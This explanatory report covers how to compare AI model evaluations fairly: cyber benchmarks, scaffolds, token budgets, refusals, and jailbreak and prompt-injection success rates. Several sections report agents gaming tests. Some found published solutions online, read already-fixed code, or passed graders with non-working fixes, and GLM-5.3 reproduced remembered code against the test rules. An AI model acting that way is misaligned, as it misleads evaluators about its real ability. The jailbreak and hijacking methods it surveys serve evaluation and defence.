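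The wording of a prompt can change a ranking. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a one-paragraph prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, compared with 95.7% for Opus 4.8, so a drop of that size would have put it behind Opus 4.8. The prompt may have helped the grader find the answer more than it helped the model solve the problem. Either way, a tester who left it out would have reported a weakness in mathematics that Z.ai's customers could remove by adding the prompt.

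Testers who rent a model from a hosting company leave most of these decisions to the host. The host may send some requests elsewhere when its servers are busy. Large differences in speed or quality between identical runs are a warning sign. Testers can guard against this by fixing the provider in advance and sending it the same simple questions at the start and end of the test.

### Choosing the scaffold

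In agent tests, the model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Results on *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which draws its vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, show how much the scaffold can matter.

| Model | Scaffold | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 68.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Tencent's Atuin | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Tencent's Atuin | 84.8% |
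| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 84.5% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Z.ai used it for both of its entries. Atuin, described in Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), is a team of specialised agents that divide up the analysis, exploit-building and checking. Moving GLM-5.1 from Claude Code to Atuin added about 15 points, enough to match a model two versions newer. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 inside Atuin added only 0.8 points. A strong scaffold can therefore hide most of the difference between two models, perhaps because the remaining tasks are too hard for both.

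The gain may also include other differences in set-up. CyberGym has several levels, which give the model different amounts of information about the flaw. The technology company noze, in *GLM-5.3*, notes that the same model's scores differ fivefold between the levels with the least and most information. Tencent used the same method for both of its runs, so those two scores can be compared with each other, but comparing either with a leaderboard entry requires knowing that both used the same level.

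Lee and Brumley's leaderboard for ExploitBench, their exploit-building test, separates some of these effects. It includes runs with AutoNudge, which prompts a model to assess its progress and continue when it stalls or tries to quit.

| Model and scaffold | Without AutoNudge | With AutoNudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard scaffold | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's Codex | 33% | 41% |
| Mythos Preview, standard scaffold | 68% | 69% |

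The choice of set-up changes GPT-5.5's score by 12 points, while reminders add only one point to Mythos Preview's. In the standard scaffold without reminders, GPT-5.5 appears barely better than Opus 4.7, which scored 27% with AutoNudge. In Codex with reminders, GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points. Testers can spot the problem by looking for runs that ended with most of the budget unused.

CAISI runs all models in the same general-purpose scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result. The scaffold is not designed to favour any one developer, but it may still suit some models better than others. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and attributes this to its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

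To measure the most a model can do, testers should run each model with both a common scaffold and the best one its developer or users recommend, spending the same number of hours on tuning for each model. They can then report both scores. Using the recommended scaffold for only one model produces results like those in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. On a test by the security company Semgrep for one common type of access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two Claude Code configurations scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%. The two Claude Code scores are 9 points apart, and GLM-5.2 beat the higher one by only 2 points, so the result is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 is the stronger model.

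### Setting the budget

An agent's score usually rises with the number of tokens it can use, so a comparison needs a common limit. Counting the tokens is harder than it sounds because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Most of the input is text that the model has already processed and the server has stored. CAISI therefore uses weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

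Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 distinct tokens, but rereading brings its total input to 5 million. The weighted count is 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000. Simply adding output to total input would give 5.1 million, about 21 times as many. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens for each hacking puzzle and each program-rewriting task, and 500,000 for each software repair.

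These weights resemble prices. A new input token counts towards both unique and total input, so it uses 25% as much of the budget as an output token, and each rereading uses 2%. At list prices, a new input token for GPT-5.4 mini costs about 17% as much as an output token, and each rereading costs 1.7%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures are 50% and 0.4%. The weighted limit is a rough compromise between giving each model equal tokens and giving each equal money. An agent that rereads a lot uses up its allowance on V4 Pro much faster than its bill would suggest.

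Limits from different evaluators are hard to compare. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each run of "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack. That is a hundred times CAISI's limit for a puzzle in raw numbers, but nearly all of the tokens were probably reread from storage, and CAISI's weights count 100 million reread tokens as 2 million. The evidence is AISI's estimate that such a run costs $1.19 on V4 Pro. At list prices, 100 million new input tokens would cost $174 and 100 million reread ones $1.45. AISI must have used lower prices, since its estimate is below even the second figure, but the estimate is still far too low for many of the tokens to have been new.

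#### Equal tokens, time or money

A token limit penalises models that think at length, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Time is a better unit when speed matters, as in a race between an attacker and a defender. Z.ai used time limits of two and six hours for ExploitGym, one of its exploit-building tests. To keep its own servers from affecting the result, it adjusted each model's time to a typical public speed of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. The token figures below are upper limits because running tools also takes time.

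| Model | Tokens in 2 hours | Solved in 2 hours | Tokens in 6 hours | Solved in 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 828,000 | 105 | 2,484,000 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 288,000 | 36 | 864,000 | 70 |

When both models had two hours, GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many tasks as K3. When K3 had six hours, enough to use roughly as many tokens as GLM-5.3 used in two, GLM-5.3 solved 1.5 times as many. Speed therefore accounts for about half of the original ratio, and it depends on the hosting company's hardware as well as the model. A faster host would narrow the gap without any change to K3's weights.

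Giving every model the same budget in dollars changes the comparison most for cheap models. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore buy 71 runs of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had a 3% chance of completing the attack in each run and the runs were independent, 71 runs would give it an 88% chance of at least one success. Extra runs would not help if the model lacked a skill that the attack requires.

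In tests of misuse, money is the best unit for the limit, because attackers have budgets and can choose to make many cheap attempts. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should set the limit high enough that raising it no longer changes the result. AISI checked this for its narrow cyber tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task, on a larger set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same hosted models as before. Where scores are still rising at the limit, evaluators should publish the whole curve of score against spending.

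AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, but gives no measurement to support "slightly". The gains from Z.ai's mathematics prompt and from Atuin suggest that the underestimate could be larger. But GPT-5.5 also gained 12 points from a better set-up, so a standard scaffold can hold back hosted models too. The comparison would be biased only if the scaffold lowered one group's scores more than the other's.

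### Refusals as missing data

SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, did not finish running CyberGym on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused tasks. A refused task is a missing result because the tester doesn't know whether the model would have solved it.

An invented example shows how much the treatment of refusals matters. A hosted model refuses 50 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 35 of the other 50. An open-weight model refuses none and solves 60, including 40 of the 50 that the hosted model attempted. When the tester retries the refused tasks, the hosted model attempts 20 more and solves 13. Its developer later supplies a version without safeguards, which solves 65 of the 100.

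| Treatment of refusals | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 35% | 60% |
| Exclude each model's own refusals | 70% | 60% |
| Use only tasks that both attempted at first | 70% | 80% |
| Retry, then give the possible range | 48% to 78% | 60% |
| Test a version without safeguards | 65% | 60% |

Counting refusals as failures is right for a buyer who wants to know how much work the product will do, but wrong for measuring ability. Excluding refusals means comparing the models on different tasks. Models tend to refuse the most openly offensive tasks, which are often the hardest, so exclusion inflates the score of the model that refuses more. Comparing the models only on tasks both attempted removes this bias, but leaves their ability on the refused tasks unmeasured.

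Retrying works when refusals are occasional, as V4 Pro's were in AISI's tests. The tester must repeat only refused attempts, since repeating failed ones would give that model extra chances. If some tasks still have no result, the tester can report a range, counting them all as failed for the low end and all as solved for the high end. In the example, the range is 30 points wide and includes the open-weight model's score, so the test can't show which model is more capable.

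Testing a version without safeguards gives the best measure of a model's ability, but testers need the developer's cooperation to get one. For hosted models, switching off the system-level safeguards may be enough. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed and three open-weight models on 430 vulnerabilities and found that the providers' filters and fallbacks to other models accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that, in most combinations of model and scaffold, the provider's filter blocked more biology requests than the model itself declined.

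CyberDualEval also shows how refusals can distort a ranking of success rates. The open-weight models it tested had the highest rates of confirmed success on low-risk requests, 62% to 68%. Five of the closed models refused 28% to 62% of those requests. A model that refuses 62% can't score above 38% if its refusals count as failures, however able it is. Saebo and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' lead to both willingness and ability, and the success rates alone can't separate the two.

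Testers can avoid confusing refusals with errors by recording them separately. For its biology tests, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses another AI model to judge whether each answer is a refusal, regardless of whether it is correct. The hardest case is a fallback, in which the provider passes a blocked request to a weaker model without telling the tester. The reply looks like a genuine attempt and lowers the score of the model being tested, even though that model never received the question. Testers should therefore log the model name that the server returns with each answer.

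### Reading the transcripts

A high score can be as misleading as a low one, because agents can cheat. In November 2025, CAISI described how it had used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating, with people confirming each successful case. It found two kinds of cheating, in which agents either reached information that the task was not supposed to provide or satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

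On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions online in three instances and the earlier o3 in one. CAISI found no such successes by the other models, including DeepSeek's. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix, and o4-mini passed the tests on five of 498 tasks with changes that would not work as real repairs. On CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to exploit a specified flaw to produce a certain effect on a server, but several models produced the effect without exploiting that flaw.

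These numbers are small, and CAISI considers successful cheating relatively rare on most of its tests. Five tasks out of 498 are worth one percentage point. But the cheating was uneven, and on Cybench it was the more capable agents that found answers online, which could change the ranking when scores are close. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases. All these models are now old, and newer agents are better at searching.

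Cutting off the internet removes the easiest route but also stops agents from installing software they need. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai instead removed web tools and allowed connections only to essential sites, such as those that distribute Python and Debian software. An agent could still find newer code by installing the latest version of a package, as o3 had sometimes done. *ExploitGym* (2026) adds a final check, using an AI agent to judge whether a successful exploit relied on the intended vulnerability or an easier one.

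Anti-cheating checks can also be too strict. On two other tests, Z.ai found that the official rules rejected valid solutions, so it had an AI model inspect the solutions instead. That may well be an improvement, but Z.ai's card doesn't establish that every rival's score came from runs with the same change. A developer who relaxes a rule for its own model should rerun the other models under the relaxed rule.

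#### Answers from memory

A model disconnected from the internet can still use what it learned in training. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had added to open-source code. A model that remembers the original code could find such a flaw by noticing what had changed. Irregular reviewed the transcripts with the help of AI agents and found that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined.

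Pogorelec explains that the recalled code sometimes gave GLM-5.3 an early clue and sometimes supported a finding it had already reached. The rules of that test also allowed recalled code, so the 80% figure does not mean that those successes were false. A separate test explicitly prohibited reproducing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway, and a grader who looked only at the answers would have marked them correct.

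A fair comparison depends on whether other models benefit as much from recall. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, but the published accounts give no rate for them, so nobody can correct the scores. Recall is also an advantage against software the model knows, which includes much of what attackers target, but it is a poor guide to how the model would do on a company's private code. An evaluator who cares about private code should write new programs for the test.

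### Scores from different versions of a test

In Irregular's attack scenarios, which are separate from its test with planted flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 and GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12 in yet another set.

Readers can still work out a minimum lead for GPT-6 Astra over GLM-5.3 if Astra's ten scenarios were all among GLM-5.3's thirteen. In that case, GLM-5.3 completed at most three of those ten, so Astra's lead is at least six scenarios. If the sets don't overlap, readers can't work out a minimum from the scores. Nor can they rank Gemini above Astra, since the one scenario that Astra failed may not have been in Gemini's set. GLM-5.3 also needed only one success per scenario, and a model with more attempts has more chances to get one.

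Comparisons within the GLM family are more informative, if the scenarios stayed much the same. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a self-hosted GLM-5.2 completed no scenarios, although it often got through the early stages of an attack.

#### Two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench

The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI doesn't explain why it gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4%, up from 21.4% in CAISI's own report. The difference is probably not due to chance. If CAISI's ±0.9 margin is a standard error, and the joint score has a similar one, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error.

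Z.ai's model card suggests a likelier reason, a difference in scoring. It lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and Kimi K3 at 32.2%, the same figures The Decoder reported from the joint assessment. Separate runs would rarely match to the decimal for two models, so the numbers probably have a common source. For GLM-5.3, the card describes three rounds per task, apparently repeated runs, with credit for every milestone the model reaches in any of them. It attributes this method to ExploitBench's official settings. CAISI's July report describes its own version of the test and doesn't mention combining results across rounds.

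Pooling milestones across runs can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a task has 16 milestones, and a model reaches the first three in two runs and the first, second and fourth in another. Its average score is 3 out of 16, or 19%, but its pooled score is 4 out of 16, or 25%. If the joint assessment used pooled scores, this could account for GLM-5.2's extra three points, but neither institute has confirmed it.

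Other differences in set-up also affect scores. With AutoNudge on, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's version and 69% on Lee and Brumley's leaderboard, while GPT-5.5 did better in CAISI's version, with 40.7% against 34% in the standard scaffold. Mythos Preview therefore led by 16.5 points in CAISI's version and by 35 on the leaderboard. CAISI had switched off GPT-5.5's system-level safeguards, which may explain its higher score. Evaluators should take every score in a ranking from the same version of a test, even when two versions share a name.

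### How provider and price choices affected one ranking

In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security published a test that avoided several of these problems. The company generated new web applications with planted vulnerabilities, so no model could have seen them in training, and ran seven models in the same four-agent system. Each model worked on the same 100 leads in three separate runs. Infosecurity Magazine reported that two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat all five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

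| Model | Vulnerabilities found per run | Found at least once in three runs | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | Less than 100% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 100% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 93% | $9.54 |

Each application contained 14 vulnerabilities, so 93% means 13 were found and 86% means 12. DeepSeek's lead over the other two is therefore about one vulnerability per application, and GLM-5.3 comes first if models are ranked by whether they found every vulnerability at least once. The reported results don't include refusal counts for the commercial models, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from safeguards.

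The choice of provider affected DeepSeek's result. A Security switched to a fixed provider because its earlier runs through another provider had involved heavy fallback. That was the right correction, because a model can't get a fair score when substitutes answer some of its requests. But a customer who buys DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from a different company may get different results. A Security also warns against reading its speed figures as properties of the models.

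The cost comparison depends on token prices, for which A Security used Z.ai's official rates for GLM-5.3 and what it had paid providers for the other models. GLM-5.3 came out about 10% more expensive than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it would be the cheaper of the two on a host that charged a little over 9% less than Z.ai. Price changes are much less likely to erase DeepSeek's advantage, because its cost per finding would have to rise almost twelvefold to reach Gemini's. All the figures exclude the cost of finding the leads, so a full scan would cost more with any of the models.

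## Deciding when two attack success rates can be compared

Rankings by attack success rate (ASR) depend even more on the set-up than rankings by ability do, because the evaluator also chooses the attacks, the number of tries and the rule for counting a success. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, for example, reported a jailbreak rate of 94% for a DeepSeek model and 8% for American models. Readers need to know all three choices before they can conclude anything from such a gap.

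### Two conditions for a fair comparison

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, compare attack success rates to survival rates in clinical trials. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. The researchers found published jailbreak comparisons with the same flaw.

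In their notation, a threat model has three parts, M = (s, D, C). The success criterion s determines which answers count as harmful, D is the range of goals that attackers have, and C covers conditions such as access, knowledge and the number of tries. Together these define the attack success probability, α. For a single try:

α = probability that s(L(P)) = 1

Here P is a request drawn at random from D, and L(P) is the model's answer. The value of s is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Nobody can measure α exactly, because no test covers every goal and no judge is perfect. Evaluators estimate it with the ASR, using a judge J (a person or another AI model) to decide whether each answer is harmful.

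A comparison of two ASRs has to meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two values of α are worth comparing. A self-hosted open-weight model and a hosted product with a filter have different conditions C, so whether their values of α are worth comparing depends on the question.

The other condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR is a good estimate of its own α. This requires a large enough sample, test requests that represent D, and a judge that agrees with s. A confidence interval covers only the error from the limited sample. A larger sample also doesn't make two ASRs comparable if they estimate different quantities, just as adding patients wouldn't make it meaningful to compare two-year survival with three-year survival.

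Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 requests used in an earlier study fails the validity condition. The requests supposedly violated AI companies' policies, but they include a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly violates OpenAI's policy, seven are borderline and two are harmless. A model that helpfully answers the harmless requests gets a higher ASR on this set.

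### How the number of tries changes the rate

In another of their examples, a team led by Huang reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak method on Meta's Llama 2 and 31% for a rival method. For each request, the team collected 392 answers with its own method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged only that answer. The rival method produced one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking an answer this way gives only a slightly lower rate than counting a request as a success if any of the 392 answers succeeds.

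Extra tries can produce a gap of this size by themselves. Suppose a request succeeds in 1% of single tries and the tries are independent. The chance that all 392 fail is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how far an attacker could get by repetition alone. The earlier study had sent its 160 requests once each to a small version of Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and reported an ASR of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, at least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on Llama 2, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better than repetition. Still, a jailbreak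 that gets 50 tries should at least do better than sending the plain request 50 times.

The 98% figure assumes that every request has the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of extra tries depends on how much that chance varies between requests. The three invented cases below all have an average chance of 1% per try.

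| How the chances vary | ASR after 1 try | ASR after 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 98% |
| Most requests have almost no chance, and a few have a good one | 1% | 31% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

Feng and colleagues describe the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, a and b. For large numbers of tries N, they derive:

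ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − c × N^(−a)

The constant c depends on a and b. In the middle row of the table, a is 0.1, b is 9.9 and c is about 1.25. The smaller a is, the more slowly the rate rises. With 100 tries per request, this method predicted the rate after 1,000 tries to within 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 percentage points for a simpler method. One attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one after 15 tries.

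CAISI's early hijacking test, in which 25 tries raised the average ASR from 57% to 80%, also shows this variation. If every attack had had a 57% chance of working on each try, 25 tries would have raised the average to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had very little chance of working, however often CAISI repeated them.

#### Three rates from the same results

Even when the number of tries is fixed, evaluators can calculate an ASR in several ways. In this invented test, a tester tries three attacks ten times each on four tasks and records the number of successes.

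| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 18 of 40 |
| Attack B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 40 |
| Attack C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 40 |

The ASR per attempt is 21 out of 120, or 17.5%. The ASR per task is 100%, because every task has at least one success. The ASR of the best attack is 18 out of 40, or 45%.

Suppose all three attacks always succeed on task 1 and never on the others when run on a second model. Its ASR is 25% by every method. The first model looks safer than the second when ASR is calculated per attempt, but less safe when it is calculated per task or for the best attack.

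Which success rate to use depends on the attacker. The rate per task suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. The rate for the best attack suits one who copies a single known attack and uses it for everything. The rate per attempt roughly indicates the effort involved, but few real attackers would keep using attacks that never work.

An attacker who gets only one chance needs a reliable attack. For that case, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every try succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but will succeed in all ten only about 35% of the time.

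### Giving every attack the same budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods, allowing each method up to 100 calls to the model under attack for each of 200 harmful requests. They counted refused and blocked calls toward the limit and stopped working on a request after the first success. Every method needs calls to the model, and testers can count them even on a hosted model. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send too many suspicious ones.

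The ranking of the attacks changed with the number of calls allowed. Within five calls, TAP, which uses a second AI model to improve its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests to a small Llama 3.1 model. Best-of-N, which makes many attempts that each take little compute, succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. With one call, the smallest budget, a single prewritten template succeeded on 62%.

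The choice of attack can also change which model looks safer. He and colleagues tested OpenAI's older hosted model GPT-4o and its two open-weight gpt-oss models, with these results after 100 calls:

| Attack method | GPT-4o (hosted) | The two gpt-oss models (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.5% | 71.0% and 92.0% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 22.5% and 58.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 98.5% | 97.0% and 99.5% |

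An evaluator who used only Best-of-N would report that the hosted model was safer, and one who used only TAP would report the opposite. With ReNeLLM, which also rewrites prompts with a second AI model, the three models are practically equal. Each result is correct for the attack used, but none supports a general claim that hosted or open-weight models are safer.

Counting only calls to the target model leaves out some of the attacker's effort. ReNeLLM needed about four such calls per request on average, but it made many more to the attacker's own AI model. The budget also excludes writing templates by hand. He et al. did not test attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

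Since no single budget fits every attacker, evaluators should publish the ASR at each number of calls. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, along with what the tester did after an early success. A tester who stops at the first success makes few attempts on the easy requests, which lowers the rate per attempt.

### The same attacks for every model, or attacks fitted to each

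Evaluators also have to decide whether to use the same attacks on every model. A fixed set takes little effort to run, and anyone who has it can repeat the test. But developers can train their models to resist known attacks, and a model that resists them may still fail against new ones.

CAISI demonstrated this in hijacking experiments it published in January 2025. The Claude model it tested was much better at resisting known attacks than the previous version. Staff from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack simulations, although the team had not written them for those settings.

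Attacks fitted to each model are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but their results depend on the testers' skill and time. If a team spends a week attacking one model and an afternoon attacking another, the second will probably look safer. The testers may also know one company's models better than another's.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, an evaluator comparing how often a chatbot produces toxic speech in English and in French needs the same definition of toxic speech but different test material. By the same reasoning, a security comparison can use different attacks on each model as long as the goals, the success criterion and the effort are the same. For most questions about real attackers, equal effort is a better standard than an identical procedure.

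#### CAISI's hijacking test of GLM-5.2

CAISI used both approaches in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. It ran the models as office agents with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For the fixed part of the test, it combined 31 public attacks with four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on a development set of scenarios, then measured its success rate on a separate test set.

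Using a separate test set prevents luck from inflating the score. Suppose all 31 attacks have a true success rate of 10%, and an evaluator tries each on 20 scenarios. The best score will average about 26% by chance. The winning attack's expected success rate on new scenarios is still 10%.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which is a good result but weaker evidence of security than it seems. CAISI doesn't give the number of test scenarios, and even after 100 failed attacks in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. Because the attacks were public, any developer could also have trained a model to resist them.

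CAISI therefore also ran an automated search for strong attacks on each model. It ran the search five times per model and, after each new candidate attack, recorded the success rate of the best one so far. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American hosted ones. This comparison is more informative than the zero because it measures how much effort an attacker needs, counted the same way for every model.

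The automated search covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. Five runs show how much luck affects the search, but not whether the ranking would be the same for another task. The search system may also be better at attacking some families of models than others. The American models had their system-level safeguards on, so their lead may come partly from filters. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

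### Gray Swan's hijacking competition

Offering prizes is another way to find new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. The co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition.

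The gap between two models depends on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. On Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, a 17-fold difference. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, about a threefold difference. The success rate also depends on whether one divides by attempts or submissions, because participants could try an attack first and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

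Several features of the competition helped make the comparison fair. Participants saw the models under random false names, so they couldn't single out a particular company. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates.

Other conditions varied between the models. The organisers did not test DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta's SecAlign on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, because these models could not process images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in those scenarios, with an ASR of 16.2%. Without them it would still rank last, but by much less. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. In a later test, Kimi K2's ASR was 30% with reasoning and 35% without.

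The rates are also a poor guide to how often agents get hijacked in practice. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while real attackers would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

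#### How well attacks transfer between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. But none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Sonnet 4.5. In these results, at least, practising on an easily hijacked open-weight model gave an attacker almost no advantage against the most robust hosted models.

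The result of a fixed test therefore depends on where its attacks came from. Attacks collected from weak models will make the strongest models look almost invulnerable, while attacks from a strong model will produce high rates on nearly all other models. The ranking can also change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the easiest model to hijack in the competition, but when the researchers re-ran the attacks, its ASR of 45% was lower than those of Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The re-run included each model's own successful attacks, which probably raised the rates of weak models because they had more of them.

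CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for repeating such contests because static tests don't adapt as real attackers do. Gray Swan held further rounds between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the first round.

The competition's attack success rates can't be compared directly with those from Gray Swan's later tracker of agent risks, which counts successes within 15 attacks rather than per attempt. If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's 0.5% per attempt in the competition would be about 7% within 15 attempts, which is higher than the tracker's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two tests used different scenarios.

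### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

For many hijacking attacks, a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a judge has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. The judge is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these mistakes on single-try rates:

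expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. In their example, attacks succeed equally often on two models and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the error rates below put the measured success rates 14 percentage points apart.

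| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers it counts as harmful (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

To correct the bias, the evaluator can have people check a sample of each model's answers, estimate both error rates and solve the formula for α:

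α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models. The sample has to include answers that the judge counted as harmless, since otherwise the evaluator can't tell how many harmful answers the judge missed.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of two older Claude models in which a simple rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while an AI judge gave 64% and 36%.

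In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight AI judges scored the same 900 answers from one model. The share they counted as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. They disagreed much less about refusals, and the share they counted as something other than a refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%. Most of the disagreement about compliance came from three small judge models that labelled compliant answers as evasive.

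The usual check on a judge, measuring its agreement with a reference judge, would have missed this problem. On another 900 answers, one of the small judges labelled none as compliant, yet its labels matched those of Bin Safi's reference judge 78% of the time because most of the answers were clear refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers the judge put in each category. These counts would show when a judge has labelled hundreds of answers evasive and none compliant, which is a reason to examine it more closely.

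Two evaluators who report using the same judge model may still get different attack success rates if they give it different instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods that all run on the same AI model, and they differ substantially in how well they agree with people.

#### False positives add up

Repeated tries make a judge's mistakes more serious. Suppose a model refuses every request, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of the refusals as successes. If an attack counts as successful when any of its 392 tries does, the model's measured ASR will be about 98%, by the same calculation as before.

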